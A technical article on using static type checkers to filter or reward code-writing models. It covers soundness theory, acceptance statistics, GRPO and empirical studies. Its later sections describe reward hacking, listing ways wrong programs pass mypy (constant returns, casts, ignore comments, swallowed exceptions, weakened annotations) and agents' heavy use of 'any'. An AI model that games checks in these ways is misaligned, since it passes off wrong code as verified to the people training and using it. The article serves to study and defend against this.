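# Static type checkers as reward signals for code-generating models

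## What a static type checker accepts, rejects and leaves to run time

A static type checker is a tool that tests, without running a program, whether the program's operations fit the kinds of data they receive. Compilers for languages such as Java and ML include one, and Python programmers run one separately. A checker takes little compute, needs no test cases and always returns the same result for the same program. This makes it attractive for training language models to write code, which requires automatic judgements of very large numbers of programs. A checker could steer a model by selecting among the programs it writes or by supplying the reward in training, but the model might learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task. Whether a checker can steer a model without this happening depends first on what it means for the checker to accept a program, which computer scientists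 had mostly worked out long before language models could write programs.

### Types and checking

A type is a kind of data together with the operations that make sense on it. Integers support addition and strings support joining, but adding an integer to a string is a type error in most languages. In the Python function below, the programmer has written types next to the names. `words` is a list of strings, and the type after the arrow is the result's type.

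```python
def longest(words: list[str]) -> str:
    """Return the longest word in a list."""
    best = words[-1]
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > len(best):
            best = word
    return best

names = ["Ada", "Grace", "Barbara"]
print(longest(names))
```

A checker analyzes this code using types instead of values. An element of a list of strings is a string, so `word` and `best`, which starts as the last word in the list, are both strings. The length of a string is an integer, and Python can compare two integers, so the condition is valid. The function returns `best`, a string, which matches the annotation. The checker never computes which word is longest. It rejects a program that calls `longest(["Ada", 7])`, because 7 is not a string and has no length.

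If `>` is changed to `<`, the function returns the shortest word, but every type stays the same, so the checker still accepts the program. Researchers call a program functionally correct if it does what the task requires, and in practice they measure this by running it against tests. The altered function would fail any sensible set of tests. Accepting a program that is not functionally correct, like this one, is a *false acceptance*, and rejecting a program that is functionally correct is a *false rejection*.

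### What a soundness theorem promises

A checker is *sound* if the programs it accepts never produce the errors its designers set out to exclude, which are usually of only a few kinds.

The classic result, from Milner's *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978), is that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". The phrase covers only the two run-time failures possible in Milner's small language: a condition that is neither true nor false, and the use of something as a function when it is not one. Either failure produces a special value, *wrong*, which has no type. Milner proved that a well-typed expression always evaluates to a value of its type, so it cannot evaluate to *wrong*. A separate theorem shows that every expression the checking algorithm accepts is well typed.

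Most proofs today use a different method, which Wright and Felleisen introduced in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (1994). They treated running a program as a series of rewriting steps on its text. Older proofs depended on a mathematical model of what each language means, and according to *The Power of Syntax*, a one-page teaching summary of the article, they did not carry over well when a language gained new features. Wright and Felleisen's proof kept its structure as they extended it from a pure subset of ML to one with mutable references and then to one with control operators.

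Robert Harper's textbook chapter *Type Safety* states the modern theorem in two parts. The notation *e* : τ means that expression *e* has type τ, and *e* ↦ *e′* means that *e* becomes *e′* in one execution step.

- Preservation: if *e* : τ and *e* ↦ *e′*, then *e′* : τ.
- Progress: if *e* : τ, then either *e* is a finished value or there is some *e′* with *e* ↦ *e′*.

An expression is stuck if it is not a finished value and yet no step applies to it, as with the number 1 plus the string "a". By progress, a well-typed expression is not stuck now. By preservation, it is still well typed after the next step, so it is not stuck then either, and the argument repeats for as long as the program runs. (Wright and Felleisen themselves did not use the progress theorem. They analysed the stuck states and showed that none is well typed, and the progress theorem later made that analysis unnecessary.)

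Neither half of the theorem concerns the task; together they guarantee only the type of a result. `longest` can therefore return any string, including the empty one, and still meet the guarantee.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a program will produce a result. Tatlock (2016) states in university lecture notes that a program that type checks either runs forever or reaches a value. In Milner's semantics, a computation that never ends has every type. A sound checker can therefore accept a version of `longest` that keeps the annotation `-> str` but has an endless loop as its body.

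A third gap matters more for real software than for textbook languages. *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (2024), an article in the *Journal of the ACM*, calls the progress-and-preservation theorem rather weak because it applies only to programs that are well typed in their entirety. If one module switches the checker off or calls a library in another language, the theorem guarantees nothing about the whole program, however carefully the rest is typed.

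### Why a checker rejects programs that work

A checker is *complete* if it accepts every program that never produces the excluded errors, and *incomplete* if it rejects some such programs. If a language can express any computation, no checker for it can be sound, complete and always give an answer, as a three-line function can show.

```python
def t() -> None:
    simulate(machine, tape)
    print("done" + 1)
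```

Suppose that `simulate` carries out an arbitrary computation step by step and commits no type error itself. If the computation ends, Python reaches the last line and fails, since it cannot add 1 to a string. If the computation runs forever, Python never reaches that line and no type error occurs. A sound and complete checker would therefore have to accept `t` exactly when the computation runs forever. This would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, generalises this result to any property of what programs do when they run, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide such a property correctly for every program.

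Functional correctness is itself such a property, so a perfect automatic judge of it is out of reach for the same reason.

Type checkers therefore decide a property of the program's text instead of its behaviour. An ordinary checker rejects `t` because of its last line, without checking whether Python ever reaches it. Milner's paper gives an example of two programs that mean the same thing. The first gives the name *I* to the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, and applies *I* to itself. The second passes the identity function to another function, which applies its argument to itself. Milner's system accepts the first program and rejects the second, because its rules let a named definition take a different type at each use but do not allow this for a function's argument.

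That example looks contrived, but Milner offered a more practical one. Let *F* take a function *f* and return a new function that applies *f* to both members of a pair. Reversing works on a list of any type, so *F*(reverse) should work on a list of numbers paired with a list of words. His system rejects this use because it requires both members of the pair to have the same type. It accepts a version in which the programmer writes out the two reversals separately.

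Python has its own cases. Nacu and Lucanu (2025), in *Navigating the Python Type Jungle*, give a program whose relevant part looks like this:

```python
from typing import Protocol

class MyProtocol(Protocol):
    def foo(self, x: int) -> bool: ...

class Sub2:
    def foo(self, x: str) -> int:
        return 2

def f1(x: MyProtocol):
    return None

f1(Sub2())
```

`f1` is annotated to accept only objects with a method `foo` that takes an integer and returns a Boolean. The `foo` method of `Sub2` takes a string and returns an integer, so mypy, a type checker for Python, reports an incompatible argument. But `f1` ignores its argument and returns nothing, so the program runs without error. Nacu and Lucanu call mypy's report correct, and by the typing rules it is. However, mypy is rejecting a program that cannot fail, and if someone had set this program as a task, that would be a false rejection.

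Theory does not help much in estimating how much good code a checker rejects. Milner wanted an independent description of the programs that his system accepts, but admitted that he had "no idea how" to give one. He relied instead on nearly two years of use, in which the checker had caught a significant proportion of programming errors. Someone training a model similarly has to measure how much good code the checker rejects, using the kind of code that the model writes.

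### Errors that wait for run time

The checker accepts `longest([])`, a call to the earlier function that picks the longest word, because an empty list is a valid list of strings. At run time, Python tries to fetch the last element of the empty list, and the program stops with an `IndexError`.

This does not count against soundness, because most type systems are not designed to exclude this error. Harper's chapter explains the choice with division. Under the natural rule, a number divided by a number is a number, so 3 divided by 0 is well typed, but no step can evaluate it. A designer can enrich the type system until no well-typed program divides by zero, but the checker must then prove that every divisor is non-zero, which is difficult to arrange without ruling out too many programs. Most languages instead add a *dynamic check*, a test made while the program runs, which signals an error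 if the divisor is zero. Progress then needs a third case: a well-typed expression is a value, can take a step, or has incurred an error signalled by a dynamic check.

Other familiar checks work the same way. A bounds check stops the program if an array is too short for the position requested. C has no such check, so a C program may read whatever lies next in memory and carry on. In Java, a variable with an object type may hold null, which means the object is missing, and the language tests for null each time the program uses the variable. Some newer type systems catch this error before the program runs by giving "a string or nothing" its own type, so that the programmer has to handle the empty case before using the string. A downcast is a programmer's claim that a value has a more specific type than the checker can establish, for instance that a certain animal is a dog. Java tests the claim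 at run time and raises an exception if it is false, but TypeScript, a typed extension of JavaScript, does not test it.

A type checker used to judge generated code detects none of these errors. They appear only when the program runs on inputs that trigger them.

### Gradual and hybrid typing

Much Python and JavaScript code has no type annotations. *Gradual typing* allows annotated and unannotated code in the same program by using a type (`Any` in Python) that the checker treats as compatible with every other type. Programmers can then add annotations a little at a time, but type errors can go undetected when a value passes from untyped into typed code. For example, `longest(json.loads(text))` decodes JSON text and passes the result to `longest`. A static checker cannot determine what the text will contain, so the result of `json.loads` has type `Any` and the checker accepts the call. If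 the text holds a list of lists of numbers, the loop still runs to the end because lists also have lengths, and a function annotated to return a string returns a list with no error from the checker or at run time.

Whether a language catches this depends on what it checks at the boundary. *A Spectrum of Type Soundness and Performance* (Greenman and Felleisen) sorts existing designs into three approaches. The first enforces the whole type when a value crosses the boundary, and wraps the value to monitor whatever it cannot test immediately. The second adds less run-time overhead because it tests only the outer shape at the boundary, here that `words` is a list, and tests each element when typed code reads it. Either approach would have stopped the example above. The third erases the types before the program runs and checks nothing.

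Python and TypeScript do not enforce type annotations at run time. Nacu and Lucanu annotate an addition function as if it took two dictionaries and returned a list, and it runs exactly as the version annotated with integers does. Speed is a large part of the reason for leaving annotations unchecked, since checks at every boundary between typed and untyped code can slow a program down badly. One exception is a sound type system that engineers at Instagram built for a subset of Python, together with a runtime that uses the guarantee that the types are correct to make programs faster.

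*Hybrid type checking* similarly splits the checking of more precise types between compile time and run time. Suppose `longest` took a non-empty list of strings. For each call, a hybrid checker tries to prove that the list has an element. It can prove this for `names`, and it can disprove it for `longest([])` and reject that call. If the list comes from a file, the checker can do neither, so it accepts the call and inserts a run-time check before it. This avoids rejecting many good programs but makes acceptance a weaker guarantee, because the checker may have proved the claim or only deferred it to run time. A trainer who rewards acceptance by a hybrid checker would benefit from recording how many checks it inserted.

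### Where the common tools stand

Full soundness proofs exist mainly for core calculi, small formal languages that keep a few central features of a real one. Milner's is one, and Wright and Felleisen proved soundness for the core of Standard ML. A full industrial language is harder to keep sound, even when its designers intend it to be. According to Effective TypeScript's *The Seven Sources of Unsoundness in TypeScript* (2021), two researchers discovered in 2016 that Java had become unsound.

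TypeScript's designers did not aim for soundness. In a two-line example from the same article, a program reads the element at position 3 of an array of three numbers, where positions start from 0. The checker gives the result the type `number`, but at run time the value is `undefined`. Python stops with an error on `longest([])`, whereas the JavaScript program continues with a value that contradicts its type.

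*Type Compatibility*, a page of the official TypeScript handbook, describes several more such places and the reasons for them. In one, a program registers a handler that expects mouse events with a function that may pass it any kind of event. The handler could then receive a keyboard event and look for coordinates that are not there. The handbook calls this pattern unsound "but useful and common". The compiler option `strictFunctionTypes` turns it into an error, so what it means for a program to pass depends on the checker's settings.

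Mypy is similar. LWN, a news site for free software, cites Jelle Zijlstra, who has done much of the work on Python typing, as saying that full soundness has not historically been a goal for many type checkers. A contributor to the Python forum thread *Revisiting variance* says complete soundness is "absolutely not" a goal of the typing specification, partly because Python inserts no run-time casts. Python developers also collect examples of unsoundness. Under the rules in *Collecting examples of unsoundness*, each entry must be a function that is annotated as turning an integer into a string but returns the integer, and both mypy and its rival pyright must accept it. The simplest entry uses an escape hatch, a feature that switches the checker off for part of a program. Here it is a comment that tells the checker to ignore the line. More elaborate entries exploit the rules for dictionaries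 with typed fields.

Type checkers differ in how they treat missing annotations. Milner's algorithm infers the types that the programmer leaves out. It writes an equation for each use of a function and solves the equations together, so an ML program with no annotations still gets a full check. Mypy, according to its manual, is designed for gradual typing, in which the programmer can always fall back to dynamic typing. It therefore skips functions that have no annotations by default, and even `2 + 'a'` inside one passes without an error, according to mypy's *Common issues and solutions*. Unless this setting is changed, a model can get a function past mypy by leaving out its annotations.

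Type checkers and linters are both *static analysers*, tools that inspect code without running it. Linters look for suspicious or untidy code. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which counts mypy as a linter, classifies 1,551 rules from the documentation of five Python tools by what they check. Of mypy's 70 rules, 47 concern the wrong use of objects, such as using a variable before defining it. Of Pylint's 469 rules, 262 concern style or best practice. Some of the others concern behaviour, such as the rule against adding or removing elements of a list while looping over it. Pylint is not sound, because a clean report means only that no active rule matched and doesn't prove that any class of error is absent. It is not complete either, because it can flag code that works.

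Security scanners belong in the same group. A typical scanner looks for known dangerous patterns, such as user input that ends up in a database command. It misses routes its rules do not cover, and it flags input that another part of the program has already made harmless.

The literature on bug-finding tools uses these terms in other senses. Some authors call a bug finder sound if every bug it reports is real. If we treat such a tool as a checker that rejects every program in which it reports a bug, this property is completeness, because the checker never rejects a program free of those bugs. Milner used "complete" in yet another sense, for an algorithm that finds a valid typing whenever one exists. "False positive" is more confusing still, because it can refer to opposite mistakes. In a paper on bug finding it usually means an alarm about good code, but in a paper that treats the checker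 as a test for correct programs it means a bad program that passed. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

### Policy, reward and selection

A language model writes a program one token, or short piece of text, at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, the model being trained is called the *policy*. It defines a distribution π(*y* | *x*) over the programs *y* it might write for a task *x*. The *reward* *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score a program receives.

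The simplest use of a checker is *selection*, which samples several programs from the policy for the same task and keeps one that the checker accepts. Selection does not train the policy against the checker, so a wrong program that passes does so by accident.

Training changes the policy to raise its expected reward, the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) over tasks and the programs it writes for them. If the reward is 1 when the checker accepts the program and 0 when it does not, the expected reward is the acceptance rate. The task affects the reward only through any types it prescribes, so a version of `longest` whose whole body is `return ""` receives a reward of 1.

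A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. For each prompt the policy writes a group of *G* answers, and each answer receives its reward. The method then compares every answer with its own group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*A*ᵢ is the *advantage* of answer *i*. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. A cap limits how much a single update can change, and many trainers add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

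Suppose a checker accepts six of eight programs. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted program has an advantage of about +0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73. If one of the rejected programs was correct, the update pushes the policy away from a correct answer three times as strongly as it pushes it toward any accepted one. If the checker accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however many of the eight are wrong.

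*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. It does not require intent. Suppose one program in a group of eight is just `return ""`, and the other seven are real attempts at the task that each contain a type error. The empty answer receives an advantage of about +2.6, so the update makes it more probable, and the next group is likely to contain more of it.

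## Measuring how much acceptance says about correctness

Before using a type checker to select or reward a particular model's programs, a trainer can measure how well the checker's acceptance predicts that those programs are correct. This requires a sample of the programs and an *oracle*, an independent way to determine whether each one is correct, usually a set of tests.

### The calculation

Three numbers describe the sample. Let *p* be the share of programs that are correct, *r* the share of correct programs that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Programs that are both correct and accepted make up *pr* of the total, and programs that are wrong but accepted make up (1 − *p*)*f*. The probability that an accepted program is correct is therefore

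P(correct | accepted) = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, with *p* = 0.40, *r* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.60. The checker accepts 360 of the 400 correct programs and 360 of the 600 incorrect ones. Half of the accepted programs are correct, so filtering raises the share of correct programs from 40% to 50%. It also discards a tenth of the correct programs.

The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the number of correct programs for each wrong one:

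odds after filtering = odds before filtering × *r*/*f*

In the example, *r*/*f* is 1.5, so acceptance turns odds of 2 to 3 that a program is correct into even odds. Acceptance is evidence of correctness only if *r* is larger than *f*. A checker that accepts 99% of correct programs is useless as a filter if it also accepts 99% of wrong ones.

### What training does to the numbers

Suppose training with acceptance as the reward teaches the model to write wrong programs that pass the checker. If *p* and *r* stay the same and *f* rises to 1, the checker accepts 360 correct programs and all 600 wrong ones. Only 37.5% of accepted programs are now correct, compared with 40% with no filter, because the only programs the checker rejects are 40 correct ones. Under GRPO, every program with a negative advantage would be correct.

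The training curve would give no warning, because the acceptance rate has gone up from 72% to 96%.

Real training would also change *p* and *r*, and *f* might not reach 1. But the example shows why *r* and *f* depend on the distribution of programs as well as the checker, and training changes that distribution. Trainers therefore have to measure them again at checkpoints (saved copies of the model during training), using fresh samples and an oracle that plays no part in the reward. If the oracle's tests also supplied the reward, the model could learn to pass them without doing the task, and the measurement would count those incorrect programs as correct.

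### Faults in the oracle and the set-up

Some incorrect programs pass their tests. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human-written changes to open-source projects with model-written ones and ran each project's test suite. It then inspected all 212 changes by hand, tracing the code with inputs that trigger the relevant bug, and found that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. One kind of incorrect answer was an empty patch, which changes nothing and so passes any suite that has no test for the bug.

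Such mistakes make the checker look better than it is. Suppose that, in the example above, 60 of the 360 wrong programs that the checker accepted also pass the tests. Those 60 now count as correct, so the measured *r* rises to 91%, the measured *f* falls to 56%, and filtering appears to give 58% correct programs instead of 50%. The error will nearly always go in this direction. A wrong program that passes tests has at least run without crashing, so the checker probably accepts it.

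A poor set-up can also cause rejections unrelated to the model. Nepal et al. (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, sorted the compile failures of three models by cause. About 64% to 65% were not caused by the model, mostly because the code needed other parts of its project or because the dataset had lost a function's return type. The share was almost the same for a model with 350 million parameters and one with 6.7 billion, so compile rates in that study mainly reflected the benchmark.

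Python checkers have a similar weakness because they need to know the types of library functions. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) used mypy and pyright to look for misused libraries, after first giving both tools automatically generated stubs, which are files that list a library's functions with their types. The paper describes this step as critical. It makes sense to run the checker on programs known to be good before blaming a model for the checker's rejections.

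### Results for generated TypeScript

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a type checker blocks tokens during generation. Its baseline, in which the models write without this constraint, provides most of the values the formula needs. Six open models wrote TypeScript solutions to 159 problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short standalone functions, with ten runs each. The figures below are for temperature 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks its most probable tokens. The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming that every correct program compiles (*r* = 1).

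| Model | Compiles | Passes tests | Correct among accepted | Wrong programs accepted (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.8% | 35.7% | 38.9% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 98.3% | 70.4% | 71.6% | 94% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 92.6% | 50.3% | 54.3% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 98.3% | 74.8% | 76.1% | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 98.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 89% |

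Filtering by the compiler raises the share of programs that are correct by about three percentage points for Gemma-2-2B and less than two for Qwen-2.5-32B. These gains are upper limits because they assume that the compiler accepts every correct program. If it accepts only a share *r* of them, the share of accepted programs that are correct is *pr*/*a*, where *p* is the share of all programs that are correct and *a* is the share that the compiler accepts. Filtering therefore helps only when *r* is larger than *a*. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the compiler would have to accept more than 98.1% of correct programs. If it rejected one correct program in fifty, the accepted programs would be slightly less likely to be correct than the unfiltered ones.

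The assumption that *r* = 1 is hard to test with the usual set-up, because a benchmark that counts every uncompilable program as wrong makes it true by definition. Some examples in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the assumption is false, although the paper states that programs that do not compile are always functionally incorrect. One rejected function finds the largest divisor of *n* below *n* by counting down from *n* − 1. The compiler rejects it because it has no return statement after the loop and so might return nothing, but for any *n* of 2 or more the loop reaches a divisor and returns the right answer. In another example, a model collects its results in an empty array. TypeScript infers that the array can never hold anything and rejects the line that adds a number to it, although JavaScript would run that line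 without an error. Mündler and colleagues call this a well-known limitation of the compiler.

To measure *r* properly, the evaluator has to run the rejected programs as well. This is easy in Python, which ignores annotations at run time. It is possible in TypeScript too, because by default the compiler still produces JavaScript for a program with type errors.

### Why better models weaken the signal

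Filtering can improve a model's output only by removing programs, so a compiler that rejects 2% of them cannot raise the share of programs that are correct by much more than two percentage points.

Type errors also disappear faster than other mistakes as models improve. Mündler and colleagues collected 636 HumanEval answers from each model. For Gemma 2 2B, 103 failed to compile and about 450 failed the tests. For Gemma 2 27B, 15 failed to compile and about 195 failed the tests. The number of wrong programs fell by a little more than half, while the number that did not compile fell by 85%. They count programs that don't compile as wrong, so the compiler caught 23% of the smaller model's wrong programs and 8% of the larger one's. A likely explanation is that typing rules are the same in every program, so almost all the code a model trains on helps it learn them, whereas the logic differs from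 task to task. The trend is not perfectly smooth, since Gemma 2 9B has the lowest *f* in the table.

A high acceptance rate also reduces the training signal under GRPO, because a group whose answers all pass provides none. At an acceptance rate of 91.8%, at most about half of groups of eight will contain a rejected program. At 98.1%, at most one in seven will, and probably fewer, because compile errors tend to cluster on particular tasks.

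Changing the sampling temperature alone can move *f* by a similar amount. When Biagiola and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1.0, 83.3% of Gemma-2-2B's programs compiled and 28.5% passed, which puts *f* at 77%, down from 87%. After they trained this model with a type checker as its only reward, the same calculation gives 97% at temperature 0.1. On MBPP, another benchmark, *f* is 74% for the untrained model at that temperature, and filtering would raise correctness from 50.4% to 57.9%. It therefore makes sense to measure *f* on the kind of tasks, and at the temperature, that the training will use.

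All six models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have probably moved the numbers further in the same direction on problems this easy. But compilers still catch many errors in some other kinds of code. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and four other models on writing programs for the controllers that run industrial machinery. Of 6,020 attempts, 8.65% failed to compile or build, 12.39% ran to completion but behaved wrongly, and 76.41% passed. About 86% of the programs that compiled passed, so filtering out those that didn't compile raised the pass rate by almost ten points. Models may still make so many compiler-detectable errors here because there is much less public code for these controllers than for JavaScript or Python.

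How much acceptance indicates about correctness also depends on the language. *PROBE* (2026), which compared models across several languages, found that Rust had the highest proportion of programs that failed to compile. Rust also had the fewest programs that failed their tests when run, because so many never compiled. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), another multilingual comparison, compile errors were the most common failure for every model, but they made up a smaller share of stronger models' failures, while crashes and wrong answers made up more. The compiler's signal does weaken as models improve, but how much depends on the language and the task, and a trainer working in Rust can expect more from the compiler than one working in TypeScript.

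### How many compile errors are type errors

A compiler rejects programs for syntax errors as well as type errors. In the TypeScript that Mündler and colleagues tested, on average about 94% of compilation errors came from failed type checks and 6% from syntax. A tool that checked only syntax would therefore miss most of the errors the compiler catches.

The 94% is a share of compile errors, not all errors. Applying it to Qwen-2.5-32B in the table above gives type errors in about 1.8% of programs, while 17.7% of programs are wrong, so the type checker catches about a tenth of that model's wrong programs.

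The figure also does not carry over to other settings. Syntax errors were around a third of all errors in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), where some of the "C" programs turned out to be Python. In *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), missing imports accounted for 56.6% of compile errors in C++ and 35.5% in C. In Rust, 16.7% of compile errors concerned ownership and lifetimes, the rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long. A forgotten import takes one line to fix and is almost no evidence about whether the algorithm is right, but calling a function with arguments in the wrong order may reflect a wrong interpretation of the task. It would therefore help to record the kinds of errors when measuring *f*.

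### How many human bugs a type checker would have caught

In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) studied whether type checkers catch bugs in code written by people. They drew a random sample of 400 fixed bugs from JavaScript projects on GitHub. For each bug, they went back to the code just before the fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines and ran two checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. In one example, a function meant to add two numbers receives 3 and the string "0", so JavaScript joins them and the program prints "30". Once the parameters have the type `number`, both checkers report the call. The annotations also had to be consistent with the corrected program, since otherwise a false annotation could "detect" any bug.

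Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. Of the bugs that neither caught, 78% were failures to implement the specification, where the code was consistent but did the wrong thing. The checker's version made a large difference. TypeScript 2.0, which could track missing values strictly, caught 22 more of the 400 bugs than version 1.8.

*An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with mypy on 210 projects. Mypy could have prevented 15% of the corrective defects and 11% of all defects. It was best at catching mishandled missing values, and it regularly missed defects that were fixed by changing a value or by adding or removing code. *The Power of Types* (Chen, Hernández López and colleagues, 2024) looked only at bugs in which a Python programmer had used the wrong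 variable. The checkers caught a larger proportion of these bugs when the code had annotations, so a model that leaves out annotations makes *f* worse.

Catching 15% of bugs corresponds to an *f* of 85%, which is within the table's range for generated TypeScript. The agreement is partly luck, because the two sets of code had few type errors for different reasons. The human bugs had already survived testing and often review, so the easy type errors were gone, and a checker should catch a larger share of bugs in first drafts. HumanEval functions mostly use numbers, strings and arrays, which leave little room for type errors.

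Bugs in type-checked code show what a type checker misses. In *From Logic to Toolchains*, Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026) classified 633 bugs from 16 TypeScript projects. The largest group, 172 bugs, involved build tools and configuration, although 72 of them came from just two projects. Another 75 were type errors that occurred despite the checker, a category that includes loose annotations and casts to `any`. *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022) compared JavaScript and TypeScript projects and could not confirm that TypeScript prevents bugs. Comparisons between different projects are weak evidence, though, because teams also differ in how carefully they record bugs. The experiments that add types to code with a known bug are more useful here because they isolate what the checker can detect.

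### How many programs to check

To estimate a proportion *q* to within ±*d* with 95% confidence, the usual sample size is

*n* = 1.96² × *q*(1 − *q*) / *d*²

With *d* = 0.05 and the worst case of *q* = 0.5, this gives about 384, which Gao and colleagues rounded up to 400. But only correct programs count towards *r* and only wrong ones towards *f*. In the worked example, keeping the error within five points requires 139 correct programs for *r* and 369 wrong ones for *f*. A model that is right 40% of the time produces enough of both in about 615 attempts. If both estimates are off by the full five points in opposite directions, the true share of accepted programs that are correct could be as low as 47% or as high as 54%.

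Stronger models need larger samples, because they write fewer wrong programs and the differences that matter are smaller. Measuring *f* for Qwen-2.5-32B to within two points takes about 940 wrong programs, or 5,300 attempts. A five-point margin would be too wide for *r*, because filtering helps this model only if *r* exceeds 98.1%. If the checker accepts all *n* correct programs in a sample, *r* is at least about 1 − 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 158 correct programs with no rejections would be just enough to show that filtering helps.

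Detecting drift in *f* takes more wrong programs than measuring it once. A trainer needs about 590 from each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting that *f* rose from 87% to 92% between them.

These numbers assume that the programs are independent, and ten attempts at the same task are not. Biagiola and colleagues had 1,590 programs for each model at each temperature, but only 159 tasks. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.5, those programs would carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. Adding tasks is therefore better than adding attempts. Using the same tasks at every checkpoint, and keeping them out of the training data, also makes it easier to tell a change in the model from a change in the difficulty of the tasks.

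## How wrong programs pass a type checker, and what closes each route

Training against a checker raises *f*, the share of wrong programs it accepts, if the model finds wrong programs that pass. One small task, writing a function `median`, is enough to illustrate the main ways they pass. The function should return the middle number of a list after sorting, or the average of the two middle numbers if the length is even.

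```python
def median(xs: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the median of a non-empty list."""
    ys = sorted(xs)
    n = len(ys)
    return (ys[(n - 1) // 2] + ys[n // 2]) / 2
```

For an odd length, the two positions in the last line are the same, so the average is the middle number. Mypy accepts this version and, with its default settings, also accepts each of the wrong function bodies below. In the table, `cast` makes the checker treat a value as having a given type and does nothing at run time. The `--strict` option turns on a group of extra checks.

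| Body of `median` | At run time | Default | `--strict` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 0.0` | returns 0 for every list | accepts | accepts |
| `return xs[0]` | returns the first element | accepts | accepts |
| `raise NotImplementedError` | stops with an error | accepts | accepts |
| `return cast(Any, sorted(xs))` | returns a list | accepts | rejects |
| `return cast(float, sorted(xs))` | returns a list | accepts | accepts |
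| `return sorted(xs)  # type: ignore` | returns a list | accepts | accepts |

A seventh wrong version also passes under both settings:

```python
def median(xs: list[float]) -> float:
    try:
        ys = sorted(xs)
        mid = len(ys) // 2
        return (ys[mid] + ys[mid + 1]) / 2
    except IndexError:
        return 0.0
```

For a list of one or two numbers, position `mid + 1` is beyond the end, and the last two lines make the function return 0 instead of crashing. For longer lists, the result is usually too high.

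Strict mode also rejects a correct program:

```python
def middle(ys):
    n = len(ys)
    return (ys[(n - 1) // 2] + ys[n // 2]) / 2

def median(xs: list[float]) -> float:
    return middle(sorted(xs))
```

Mypy reports that `middle` has no annotations and that `median` therefore returns a value of type `Any`. So strict mode rejects one of the seven wrong versions and one of the two correct ones.

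Casts and ignore comments switch the checker off. A model can also weaken the annotation, for instance by declaring that `median` returns `object`, Python's type for any value. Raising an error and swallowing one both move the failure to run time. A model that edits existing code can delete the behaviour that caused the checker's report. Finally, a version of `median` that contains only `return 0.0` or `return xs[0]` is well typed but wrong.

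Each of these routes needs its own countermeasure, and closing one leaves the others paying full reward.

### Expressions that fit every type

A type describes the value that an expression produces, if it produces one. An expression that never produces a value can't produce one of the wrong type, so type systems let it take whatever type the surrounding code requires. For example, the usual rule for exceptions is that `raise` *e* has type τ for every type τ.

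Programmers rely on the rule that an expression that never returns a value can have any type. In ML, a safe division might read `if y = 0 then raise Div else x div y`. Both branches of a conditional must have the same type, so `raise Div` has to count as an integer here and as a string in some other function. Rust's placeholder for unwritten code, `todo!()`, stops the program when it runs, but the compiler accepts it wherever it expects a value. Haskell's `undefined` serves the same purpose and can also have any type.

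A computation that never ends has every type in Milner's semantics, and type inference gives the same result. Take the ML function `fun f x = f x`, which calls itself forever. The checker initially gives the argument type α and the result type β. The body applies `f` to `x`, which fits these types and returns a β. Nothing else constrains α or β, so the inferred type says that `f` takes a value of any type to a value of any type. In Python, a `median` whose whole body is `return median(xs)` passes mypy for a similar reason, although Python stops it with an error after about a thousand nested calls.

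Some languages exclude endless computations. Agda and Rocq, in which people write machine-checked proofs, have termination checkers because an endless computation could otherwise have any type and so count as a proof of any statement. In their simplest form, these checkers require each recursive call to receive a piece of the original argument. That rejects some correct programs, including quickselect, a fast way to compute a median. Quickselect picks an element, splits the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeats on the part that contains the median. It always ends because the parts get shorter each time, but they are new lists rather than pieces of the old one, so the programmer has to supply a proof that they shrink. A median function that only runs `return 0.0` is wrong, but it terminates at once and passes. For ordinary code, a time limit on test runs is an easier defence against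 endless loops, but it requires running the program.

### Switching the checker off

AI coding agents often use escape hatches. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by five agents with 269 by people, all concerning TypeScript types. On average, the agents' pull requests added the type `any` 2.16 times and the human ones 0.24 times. The agents also used more type assertions, which are TypeScript's casts, and more non-null assertions, which declare without a test that a value is present.

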